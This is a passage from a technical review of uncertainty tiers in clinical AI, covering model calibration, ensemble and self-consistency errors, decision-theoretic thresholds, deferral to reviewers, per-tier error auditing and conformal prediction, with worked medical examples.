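All six models were wrong together on 138 scans, and 117 of these were missed bleeds. The detector missed 532 bleeds, so more than a fifth of its misses received the highest confidence. Most of the shared errors involved very faint bleeding or features that look like blood, such as calcium deposits. In a subset of 281 scans annotated in detail by radiologists, blood volume had the most influence on whether the networks agreed about a bleed. Agreement therefore reflects how obvious a bleed is, and the monitor is weakest on the small bleeds where a radiologist would most want a warning.

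Fang and colleagues are particularly concerned about these unanimous errors because they could give clinicians false confidence. Using different network designs doesn't guarantee independent errors. The detector's maker does not disclose its training data, which could include the same public scans. Fang's team hopes training on artificial examples of difficult cases will help.

The monitor's value also depends on how common bleeds are. The team resampled the scans so that 30%, 15% or 5% showed a bleed, and assumed that radiologists would correct every error in the decreased tier. The table compares the relative gain in accuracy with the false alarms, which are reviews of results that were already correct.

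| Scans with a bleed | Detector reports a bleed: gain / false alarms | Detector reports no bleed: gain / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

When bleeds are rare, a larger share of the detector's alerts are false, so correctly identifying which alerts to doubt helps more. At 5% prevalence, the detector is already right on 98% of the scans it clears, so extra review of those scans mostly wastes time. Stanford's emergency scans had a prevalence of about 6.5%, near the bottom row of the table.

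Prevalence also affects how often the top tier is right. If the detection rates from the test set held at 5% prevalence, a bleed alert with full agreement would be right about 66% of the time instead of 97%. That is still better than the 46% for all the detector's alerts, but lower than most doctors would expect from a green label.

The monitor improved with more training scans, up to about 10,000, and four or five networks were a good number to start with. At 5% prevalence, though, small networks trained on 5% of the data did best, perhaps because larger ones had adapted too closely to the training set's 41% prevalence.

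### Asking a language model for its confidence

Language models don't have a ready-made confidence score like an ordinary classifier's. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* explains that a classifier gives an explicit probability for each class, while a language model generates text piece by piece. Each piece has a probability, but it measures how likely that piece is to come next. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, "next-word probability is not pre ...". (Pre-test probability is a patient's chance of having a disease before a test.) Some commercial services don't disclose word probabilities, so many developers prompt the model to state its confidence as a number.

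Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested how closely models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They grouped each model's answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers in each group.

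| Model | Accuracy | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

GPT-5's gap is half that of the older GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.5, the second most accurate model, ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. The average gap also varied by subject, from 4.1 points for skin disease to 14.1 points for social and preventive medicine. Using the same cut-off for every subject would therefore result in different error rates, although the researchers did not control for question difficulty.

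Good calibration on ordinary questions may not carry over to questions without a right answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from the same exam collection. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with an average stated confidence of 81%, while Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, was right half the time with an average confidence of 99%. Adding warnings that the information might be incomplete barely changed any model's confidence. The researchers then replaced the right option in every question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer."

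GPT-5 chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. But its average confidence fell to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 19% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. A rule based on stated confidence would have stopped many of the answers that GPT-5 failed to withhold. The test is somewhat unfair because it removes only the right option and leaves all the information in the question. Deleting facts from the question, as Machcha and colleagues did, is closer to what happens in a clinic.

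The same experiment shows that two confidence scores from one model can conflict. With the correct option removed, Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97% but assigned its chosen letter an average probability of 28%.

Stated confidence was less reliable on photographs. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, gave 78 cases to Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini. Gemini's first choice matched the consensus of two dermatologists 29.1% of the time, about as often as a third dermatologist's (28.6%). The models rated their confidence from one to five, and these ratings were too high and had almost no relation to case difficulty. Such a score can't sort cases into tiers, wherever the thresholds are set. The cases were few and harder than average, and none of the three models was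 its maker's strongest.

Newer and larger models generally do better, but not always, and the evidence on the most recent ones comes from outside medicine. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions about mathematics, spatial reasoning, exact wording in books and facts that a model could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and reporting the true chance of being right.

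*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested later models on general question answering. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence scores fell between 90% and 100%. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. A hospital can't infer from a model's release date or exam results that the model's stated confidence is usable.

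### Agreement across repeated answers

A developer can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, instead of asking it for a number. Answers that change from run to run show uncertainty that a single fluent answer would not. But because every run uses the same model, an error learned in training can recur each time.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often a model's answers are wrong even when they all agree. They drew eight answers to each medical exam question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, all eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model of similar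 size trained for medical reasoning, got 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers wrong.

Since the votes are identical in all these cases, the team looked for other signs of whether an answer was right. They first checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, on the theory that right answers share a reason while wrong ones have improvised justifications. This check was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.587 on MedQA. They then had the system search for documents that favoured the other options and answer again with those documents available. Across three sets of questions, Qwen3-8B changed 14 to 27% of its wrong unanimous answers and 3 to 6% of its right ones. Irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong answers, so the counter-evidence itself seems to have had an effect.

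Combining both checks with word probabilities raised the AUC to 0.730, a useful gain. However, roughly three-quarters or more of the unanimous errors remained after the challenge, and the extra search took a median of 114 seconds per question. The experiments covered only models with about eight billion parameters. Stronger models should make fewer errors on such questions, but repeated runs of a strong model also share the same training, so they could still agree on a wrong answer.

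### Training a model to express uncertainty

The remaining approach is to build uncertainty into the model's training. CURA, a method from Wang and colleagues, adds two penalties when training a risk model. One penalises wrong predictions made with low uncertainty. The other pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the share of the 100 or 200 most similar patients in the training data who had the outcome.

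With BioGPT, CURA cut the Brier score for death within seven days from 0.032 to 0.015 and improved it on four other tasks. False reassurance, where a patient who goes on to have the outcome had received both a low risk and a low uncertainty, also became less common on most tasks. Calibration improved similarly with two other clinical language models, BioClinicalBERT and ClinicalBERT. All three are small and old by 2026 standards. The team did not test commercial models, largely because the rules for the patient data forbid sharing it with outside companies.

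Only 0.88% of the patients died within seven days, so a forecast of 0.88% for every patient would have a Brier score of about 0.009, better than CURA's 0.015. That forecast would be useless for choosing whom to examine, while CURA ranks patients well (AUC 0.892). But CURA's worse Brier score suggests that its predicted risks are still inaccurate, probably too high, because the training gave extra weight to the rare deaths.

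CURA's uncertainty is also the entropy of the predicted risk, not a separate measurement. The team counted a patient as falsely reassured if the predicted risk and the uncertainty were both below 0.1. The uncertainty falls below 0.1 only when the predicted risk is under about 1.3%, so the two conditions amount to a single cutoff on risk. A patient unlike anyone in the training data will therefore get a low uncertainty whenever the predicted risk is very low.

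Training can also target the confidence a model states in words. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) applied such training to two models, with four and seven billion parameters, that answer questions about medical images. After training, their stated confidence still did not meaningfully separate right from wrong answers on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning.

ConfiDx is trained to recognize a different kind of uncertainty, which arises when a patient's notes don't contain enough evidence for a diagnosis. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient with chest pain and breathlessness who, without clear images of the heart's arteries, could have either a heart attack or a stress-related heart condition. They trained four open models of 70 billion parameters on notes annotated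 against formal diagnostic criteria. Before training, the best of the four scored 6% for recognizing uncertain cases. After training, they scored 59 to 66%, falling to an average of 47% on diseases absent from the training data and 50% on notes from a second hospital system. The models correctly explained the uncertainty only 21 to 25% of the time.

On published case reports, ConfiDx recognized 80 to 90% of uncertain cases. On one set of these reports, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 recognized 45 to 65%. All five are much weaker than the models of late 2026, so ConfiDx's advantage may have shrunk. ConfiDx can show a doctor which test is missing, which a percentage cannot. But it checks for gaps in the notes, not for its own errors, so it would have no basis for flagging a wrong diagnosis that appears to meet every criterion.

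## Setting the thresholds between tiers

To turn a score into tiers, someone must choose the values at which green becomes amber and amber becomes red. Van Daalen and colleagues based their thresholds on the spread of distances among training patients, and advised clinics to adjust them to the consequences of a mistake. Clinics can use decision theory to do this, starting from how bad each kind of mistake would be.

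### Two thresholds from three costs

Let *p* be the probability that a head scan shows a bleed, and suppose the software has three options. It can release the scan, flag it so that the stroke team acts at once, or send it to a radiologist for review. Releasing does harm only if there is a bleed, so its expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging does harm only if there is no bleed, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Review costs the same in both cases, as long as the radiologist is always right. Choosing the cheapest option gives two thresholds:

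- Release when *p* ≤ review cost ÷ cost of a miss.
- Flag when *p* ≥ 1 − (review cost ÷ cost of a false alarm).
- Review everything in between.

If a miss has a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a review 1, the software should release scans with a risk of up to 1%, flag those with a risk of at least 80% and send the rest for review. A scan with a 10% risk would have an expected loss of 10 if released, 4.5 if flagged and 1 if reviewed. Only the ratios matter, so the losses can be in any unit.

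| Miss | False alarm | Review | Release up to | Flag from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 1% | 80% |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 2% | 60% |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 0.5% | 80% |
| 100 | 5 | 4.8 or more | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Doubling the review cost narrows the middle tier from both ends. The upper threshold moves 20 points and the lower one moves one point, but the lower move probably affects more patients because most emergency scans carry a low risk. At the edge of the green tier, the hospital now accepts one missed bleed per 50 released scans instead of one per 100. Doubling the cost of a miss moves only the lower threshold, because the upper one separates review from flagging, and neither misses a bleed if review is perfect.

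The middle tier disappears when the two thresholds meet. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) shows that review is worthwhile only if its loss is less than (miss loss × false-alarm loss) ÷ (miss loss + false-alarm loss). With losses of 100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, that limit is 500 ÷ 105, or about 4.8. If the loss for review is higher, a single cut-off at 4.8% separates release from flag.

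A hospital can also run the calculation backwards to find the trade-off an existing tier implies. In the Boston series, 43 of the 729 low-probability scans showed an urgent abnormality. Releasing all 729 without review would be justified only if missing one urgent abnormality were considered less bad than doing about 17 reviews (729 ÷ 43), which few hospitals would accept.

### Chow's rule and the doctor's version

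Chow's reject rule from 1970 is the special case in which all errors carry the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *t* for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its best answer has a probability of at least 1 − *t*. With two possible answers and *t* = 0.2, it answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is at least 80%, answers "no" when it is at most 20%, and rejects the cases in between. At *t* = 0.5 it always answers, because the better of two answers is always at least 50% likely.

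*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of a threshold a case falls. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision if no threshold lies between them. A score can therefore be wrong over most of its range without doing harm, as long as it is accurate near the thresholds. But when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, one threshold is close to zero, and telling a 1% risk from a 3% risk takes a lot of data.

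Medicine reached a similar rule by another route. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat, or order a test first. Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, and above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worthwhile only in between. Their thresholds take account of the test's errors and risks. In terms of costs, they are

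testing threshold = (T + (1 − Sp) × F) ÷ (Se × M + (1 − Sp) × F)

test-treatment threshold = (Sp × F − T) ÷ (Sp × F + (1 − Se) × M)

where M is the harm of leaving the disease untreated, F the harm of treating someone without it, and T the cost of the test. Se (sensitivity) is the share of sick patients the test detects, and Sp (specificity) the share of healthy patients it clears. With a perfect test, both formulas reduce to the release and flag rules above.

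*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of how far apart sensible thresholds can be. A doctor may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* extends the threshold model to referral, the decision closest to escalation, but uses the thresholds to explain what doctors do rather than what they should do. Doctors seldom calculate their thresholds. According to *The threshold model revisited*, they tend to act above or below the thresholds the theory prescribes, and differences between their personal thresholds may explain part of the large variation in medical practice. Software with a fixed rule would remove some of that variation, but it would also apply one set of values to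 every patient.

### When nobody can name the costs

The weak point of all these rules is the list of costs they require. Hu observes that the costs of errors may be known from the application, while the cost of a rejection generally isn't. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) shows that a designer can set a threshold without specifying the cost of rejection. The designer can either fix a tolerable error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. Both approaches lead to the same form of rule as specifying the cost does, which is to answer when the expected error is below a cut-off. A hospital can therefore start from whichever quantity it can specify. If it chooses a target error rate, conformal prediction can add a statistical guarantee, as in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). The resulting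 cut-off still implies a cost of rejection, which is worth calculating in case it is absurd.

A designer can put the penalties for wrong decisions in a language model's prompt and let the model weigh them. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested this on robots that must execute, question or refuse an instruction. The penalty was 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the penalties mean that the robot should execute it when it is at least 94.7% likely to be clear, refuse it below 40%, and otherwise ask.

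Derner used three small current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. A separate program that estimated the probabilities and applied the cost rule averaged a cost of 0.28 per household instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included a prompt listing all the costs. The program executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The size of the gain is uncertain because the program's advantage was statistically significant in only half of the comparisons in two new robot settings, and because Derner settled the procedure for choosing the program's design after seeing test results.

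A simpler version relied on a vote among ten repeated answers. For two of the six model set-ups, even a unanimous vote for "clear" left the estimated risk too high to meet the threshold, so the robot never carried out a clear instruction. Strict thresholds need a finely graded score. Ten repeated answers can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk, which a release rule for head scans must do.

### When *p* itself is unusable

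The cost rule assumes that *p* is a reliable probability. That assumption fails for the patient with a mechanical heart pump, because the model that estimated the 2% risk had no such patients in its training data. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs a case in which a system following Chow's rule would answer every input, although the best policy is to decline them all.

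Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule for when to decline. It adds a term for unfamiliarity to the expected cost of answering:

expected cost of answering + (A − B) × (π ÷ (1 − π)) × *g*

Here π is the share of patients who come from outside the population the model learned from, A is the loss from answering for one of them, and B is the loss from correctly declining. The ratio *g* compares how common this patient's measurements are among outsiders with how common they are among familiar patients. The system should decline if the total exceeds the loss from declining a familiar case.

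Suppose that 1% of patients are outsiders, that answering for an outsider carries an average loss of 20, and that declining carries a loss of 1 for anyone. Each unit of *g* then adds about 0.19. For a patient with a 0.5% risk of a bleed, releasing the scan carries an expected loss of 0.5 before this term is added. If *g* is 1, the total is 0.69 and the software can still release the scan. If *g* is 10, the total is 2.4 and it should decline. Once *g* passes 5.2, the added term alone exceeds the loss from declining, so the case is too unfamiliar for *p* to be used and the software should decline even if the predicted risk is zero.

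In a test on artificial data, Franc and his co-authors required a system to accept at least 70% of familiar cases and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. A score combining expected error with unfamiliarity was wrong on 13.3% of the familiar cases it accepted, compared with 15.7% for unfamiliarity alone. Expected error alone couldn't meet both limits. But the derivation assumes that the designer knows what unfamiliar patients look like, which is rarely true, so real systems have to replace the unfamiliarity term, *g*, with a substitute such as distance from the training data.

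A cruder design filters out unfamiliar cases before the model makes a prediction. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any model and makes the reason for abstaining clear, but often performs worse because it does not account for the model's errors. This may be a good tradeoff for a clinical tool that can show the doctor the reason.

### Answering only the easy cases

Every threshold is a trade-off between errors and coverage, the share of cases the system answers. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off across all thresholds. To draw it, the developer ranks the test cases by confidence and calculates the error rate for the most confident case, then for the top two, and so on until every case is included. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) plots this curve for software that classifies cervical smears and defers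 the least certain ones.

The curve usually rises from left to right because the confident cases tend to be the easy ones. Suppose software reads 100 scans and gets 1 of the 60 obvious ones and 12 of the 40 hard ones wrong. Its error rate is 13% if it answers everything and 1.7% if it answers only the obvious ones. Abstaining doesn't make the software better at reading any scan, and the doctor still has to read the 40 hard ones. Doctors might also read the 60 obvious ones just as well without the software.

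*Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (Van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether a patient with a first episode of psychosis will be in remission after four or ten weeks of treatment. The model combines the predicted probability with its uncertainty and assigns one of seven grades, from "definite no-remission" through "unsure" to "definite remission". Adjusting for uncertainty can turn a prediction of 100% into anything from 60% to 100%. The team measured accuracy at four levels of caution. The table gives medians over six prediction tasks, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

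| Predictions the doctor uses | Coverage | Accuracy | Wrong predictions per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 61% | 39 |
| All but the middle "unsure" grade | 90% | 67% | 30 |
| "Probable" and "definite" | 48% | 86% | 7 |
| "Definite" only | 16% | 95% | 1 |

At the strictest level the model is nearly always right, but it gives no help with 84% of patients, who probably include most of those the psychiatrist is unsure about. Its overall accuracy at four weeks was 65 to 69%. Predicting remission for everyone would have been right about as often, since 250 of 371 patients (67%) went into remission in the first phase of the trial. Any value is therefore in the confident grades, but the evidence for them is weak. Four of the six tasks had only 72 patients each, of whom 11 to 15 were graded "definite", and the figures come from cross-validation within one trial.

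Developers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that one very confident error affects this area too much. If the most confident of 1,000 answers is wrong, the curve starts at an error rate of 100%, although the mistake affects 0.1% of patients. The paper proposes counting undetected errors as a share of all cases, answered or not, as the last column of the table does. This measure is closer to what a hospital needs to know, but it also improves when the software answers fewer cases, so coverage still has to be reported beside it.

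### How good the reviewer is

The thresholds so far assume a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that the radiologist misses one bleed in ten but never raises a false alarm. With the original costs of 100, 5 and 1, Pauker and Kassirer's formulas give a release threshold of 1.1%, up slightly from 1%, and a flag threshold of 27%, down from 80%. For a scan with a 50% risk, the expected cost is 2.5 if the software flags it and 6 if the radiologist reviews it, because review now carries a 5% chance of a miss. A hospital with weaker reviewers should therefore let the software call the stroke team at a much lower risk.

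Derner proves that, in general, the penalty for asking is the penalty for the question itself plus the expected penalty from whatever happens after the answer. In the robot example, asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2 instead of 1, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. The extra 1 corresponds to a one-in-twenty chance of an error with a penalty of 20.

Reviewers are also better at some cases than others, and a fixed miss rate ignores that. Learning-to-defer methods use past decisions to estimate when a human is likely to do better than the model. If the software is right on 70% of a certain kind of scan and the available radiologist on 60%, the software should keep the case even though its confidence is low. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, trace the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar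 and Sontag (2020), who trained the model and the deferral rule together. Later methods add a rule to a finished model, which suits a hospital that has bought its software. In both cases, the rule depends on the quality of the record of what reviewers decided and whether they were right, and it can go out of date when the staff change.

### When there are too few reviewers

A threshold that sends 160 scans to review is of little use on a night when the radiologist can read only 100. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that capacity limits have to hold for each batch of cases, such as a working day. A workload that is manageable on average over a month can still exceed what staff can handle on a given day.

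Saketos and colleagues build the queue into the threshold. Their system defers a question when the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

1 − (marginal cost of deferring ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

The marginal penalty for deferring a question includes the expert's time and the extra waiting it causes for the questions behind it. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert finishes a question in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds eight. If waiting carried no penalty, the system would defer to the expert whenever the model's accuracy was below 75%. With the waiting penalty, the threshold never exceeds 69%, and it falls as the queue grows. When the queue is full, the system has to give the model's answer, however doubtful.

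That may be tolerable for a customer-service desk, but in an emergency department it would release the most worrying cases at the busiest time. A safer fallback is to withhold the output and tell the doctor in charge that nobody has reviewed the scan. Otherwise, a shortage of reviewers acts like a higher review cost, which raised the release threshold from 1% to 2% in the earlier example. The meaning of green would then change between a quiet morning and a Saturday night, though the colour would look the same. To keep that meaning constant, a hospital has to hold the release threshold fixed and handle the surge with more staff or longer waits.

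The thresholds also can't rely on the raw score alone, which Saketos and colleagues took from agreement among 20 repeated answers. On medical exam questions, unanimous answers were often wrong, and a rule that used the agreement score without correction had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the team's best learning method. But a system that learns its thresholds finds out whether it was right only on the cases it defers. If it becomes too optimistic about a confidence level, it stops deferring those cases and never receives the corrections. The team's method reduces this risk by assuming the worst about any level with few reviewed cases. It also assumes that experts are always right, which makes deferral look better than it would be on a ward.

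### Patients on either side of the line

Any cut-off puts some near-identical patients in different tiers. With a release threshold of 1%, a patient at 0.9% goes home without review and a patient at 1.1% sees a radiologist, although no doctor could tell the two apart.

The usual reply is that a properly derived threshold is the point where both options have the same expected loss, so it matters little which side a borderline patient falls on. Releasing the patient at 1.1% has an expected loss of 1.1, against 1 for a review, a difference of a tenth of a review. *The threshold model revisited* gives another reply, that a doctor must either act or not even though evidence comes in degrees. Without tiers, each doctor would draw the line privately, and probably in a different place.

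These replies are sound, but they justify the decision better than the colour. The uncertainty in a risk of 0.9% may be larger than the 0.2 points that separate the two patients, and a repeated blood pressure reading could swap their tiers. A user who sees green and amber will assume a larger difference than that. Adding grades, as van Opstal and colleagues did, makes each step smaller but creates more borders. Showing the number beside the colour is easy and lets the doctor see that a case is borderline.

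The first reply also depends on how the threshold was chosen. Van Daalen and colleagues' patient with the chest lump missed green by 0.01. That threshold wasn't set by weighing the consequences of each choice, so there is no reason to think green and amber were equally good choices for him.

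## Checking each tier against its real error rate

Once a hospital has set its thresholds, it has to measure how often each tier is wrong, because a tier can have too many errors even when overall calibration is good. Suppose software grades 10,000 outputs and marks 9,000 of them green with a stated confidence of 99%, but only 98% of those are right. The other 1,000 are perfectly calibrated. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy is then 0.9 percentage points, far smaller than the 6 points of the best-calibrated language model in Boie and colleagues' test. But the green tier contains 180 errors, twice the 90 implied by its stated confidence.

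If a system's accuracy is one percentage point below its stated confidence, the difference hardly matters at 60%, but at 99% it means twice as many errors as expected, in the tier that people check least. A hospital therefore has to check each tier separately by collecting the cases that received each label, finding out what was really wrong with the patients, and counting the errors.

A tier's errors should also be counted as a share of all urgent cases. In the Boston series, the low-probability tier had an error rate of only 6%, but a hospital that released its scans would miss 43 of the 185 urgent abnormalities in the whole series, or 23%. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for each rule it audits, because either can look acceptable when the other does not.

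### How many cases a claim needs

If a developer checks *n* green cases and finds no errors, the true error rate *p* could still be above zero. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* (the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded). A developer therefore needs about 300 clean cases to claim an error rate under 1 in 100, and about 3,000 to claim one under 1 in 1,000. Any errors among the cases raise the number required.

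| Errors found | Cases needed for "under 1 in 100" | Cases needed for "under 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 |

A safe tier can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the claimed limit, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 cases is only 22%. A developer who tests only the minimum number of cases is therefore likely to fail to support the claim, even for good software.

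If the claim is about the share of bleeds that the software releases, only scans with a bleed count towards the sample size. To show that this share is under 1%, a hospital needs about 300 bleeds with none released. At the Danish hospital's prevalence of 7.5%, finding that many means labelling about 4,000 scans.

Testing several claims at once makes each test harder to pass. Every test is another chance to pass by luck, so the developer has to divide the 5% allowance for mistakes among all of them. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, calculate this effect for software that reads medical images and recommends an action. They define an error as a severe case that gets a harmful recommendation, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. In a collection of chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, they had 366 severe cases for checking the error rate.

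Supporting a single claim that the error rate was under 1% would have required 299 severe cases without an error. Testing one decision rule together with the other claims about it would have raised that requirement to 459 cases, and testing the full list of candidate rules raised it to 1,233. The chosen rule made harmful recommendations for only 0.5% of severe cases in a separate test. After correction for multiple testing, however, the 366 cases supported only a claim of under 4.7%.

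### Outcomes that arrive late or wrong

This calculation requires knowing the outcome of every case. A radiologist's report may show within hours whether a patient had a brain bleed. Li and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether lung cancer patients will die within two years, so the outcome takes two years to learn. Of 211 patients, only 123 had complete measurements and a known outcome, and 28 of those had died.

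Li and colleagues needed the few labels that arrived to adjust the scores to the local death rate, set the thresholds and test the result. Within a given test, they never used a patient's label for more than one of these tasks, because thresholds tend to look better on the patients used to set them.

Some patients drop out of the records before their outcome is known. Assuming they all stayed well makes a green tier look safer than it is, and leaving them out can bias the result if sicker patients are more likely to drop out. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) corrects for this by giving more weight to observed events that were less likely to be recorded. An event counts twice if similar patients had a 50% chance of still being in the records when it occurred. The correction relies on a model of who drops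 out. A more complex version still works if that model is wrong, provided the model of patients' survival is right.

Green scans are released without review, so their errors come to light only if the patient returns. A hospital can collect the missing outcomes by having a radiologist read a random sample of green scans. If the radiologist reads one in ten, collecting 3,000 outcomes takes 30,000 green scans.

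The outcome labels can also be wrong. If the reference readers miss one bleed in five at random, a tier with a measured limit of 1 in 1,000 has a true limit of 1 in 800, which is probably tolerable. It is much worse if the readers miss the same faint bleeds as the software, because those errors are never counted, however many scans the hospital collects.

### Conformal prediction

Counting errors tests a tier after someone has set its threshold. Conformal prediction instead uses labelled local cases to choose the threshold, so that a limit on errors holds from the start. The usual version, split conformal prediction, doesn't require retraining the model. Suppose a hospital will accept a 10% error rate from its bleed detector and has 99 labelled scans that the detector was not trained on.

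1. For each scan, staff subtract the probability that the detector gave to the true answer from 1. A high score means that the detector gave the truth a low probability.
2. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. (The general rule is to multiply *n* + 1 by one minus the error limit, and round up.)
3. For a new scan, the software scores both possible answers in the same way and keeps each answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

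If the threshold is 0.7, the software keeps any answer with a probability of at least 30%. A scan with a 95% probability of a bleed gets only the answer "bleed", and a scan at 50% gets both "bleed" and "no bleed". *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* explains that the set of answers to a yes-or-no question can contain either answer alone, both, or neither. The set can be empty only when the threshold is below 0.5. Li and colleagues turn these sets into tiers by releasing patients whose set contains only "no event", flagging those with only "event", and sending the rest to a human.

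The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new scan comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of its true answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds for any detector, though a bad one produces more sets with both answers.

The 90% here is set coverage, the share of cases whose set contains the truth, which can differ greatly from a tier's accuracy. A set with both answers is never wrong, so all the errors fall on the other cases. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports set coverage close to the intended 90% for software that predicts premature birth from electrical signals of the womb. But 72.7% of the sets contained both outcomes, and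 27.3% gave a single answer. If set coverage was exactly 90%, 37% of the single answers were wrong (10 ÷ 27.3), so the 90% guarantee would not justify colouring them green.

Averaging over different actions causes a similar problem. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) point out that a treatment policy can be safe on average but unsafe when it recommends surgery, because its safer recommendations lower the average error rate. They propose setting a separate threshold for each action. Another option is to calibrate separately on patients who have the condition, but by Li and colleagues' formula this requires at least nine such patients for a 10% error limit and 99 for a 1% limit. With fewer, the software can never rule out the condition, so it releases no patients.

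The 90% is also an average over many possible calibrations, whereas a hospital usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) recalibrated a colon tissue classifier many times on different small samples. Average set coverage was above 90%, as the theory requires, but with 10 images per calibration, 19% of the calibrations gave set coverage below 85%. That shortfall disappeared with 200 images. The guarantee is valid for any sample size, but a hospital that calibrates on 10 labelled cases could end up with a poor threshold and not know it.

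### Learn then Test

A tier needs a limit on its own error rate, and one that applies to the single calibration the hospital actually performs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a procedure for this. The developer first chooses an error limit, say 5%, and an acceptable chance that the procedure will approve a threshold that breaks it, say 10%. The steps are then:

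1. List candidate thresholds, from the strictest to the loosest, before looking at the calibration cases.
2. For each threshold, assume that the true error rate among the cases it would answer is above 5%.
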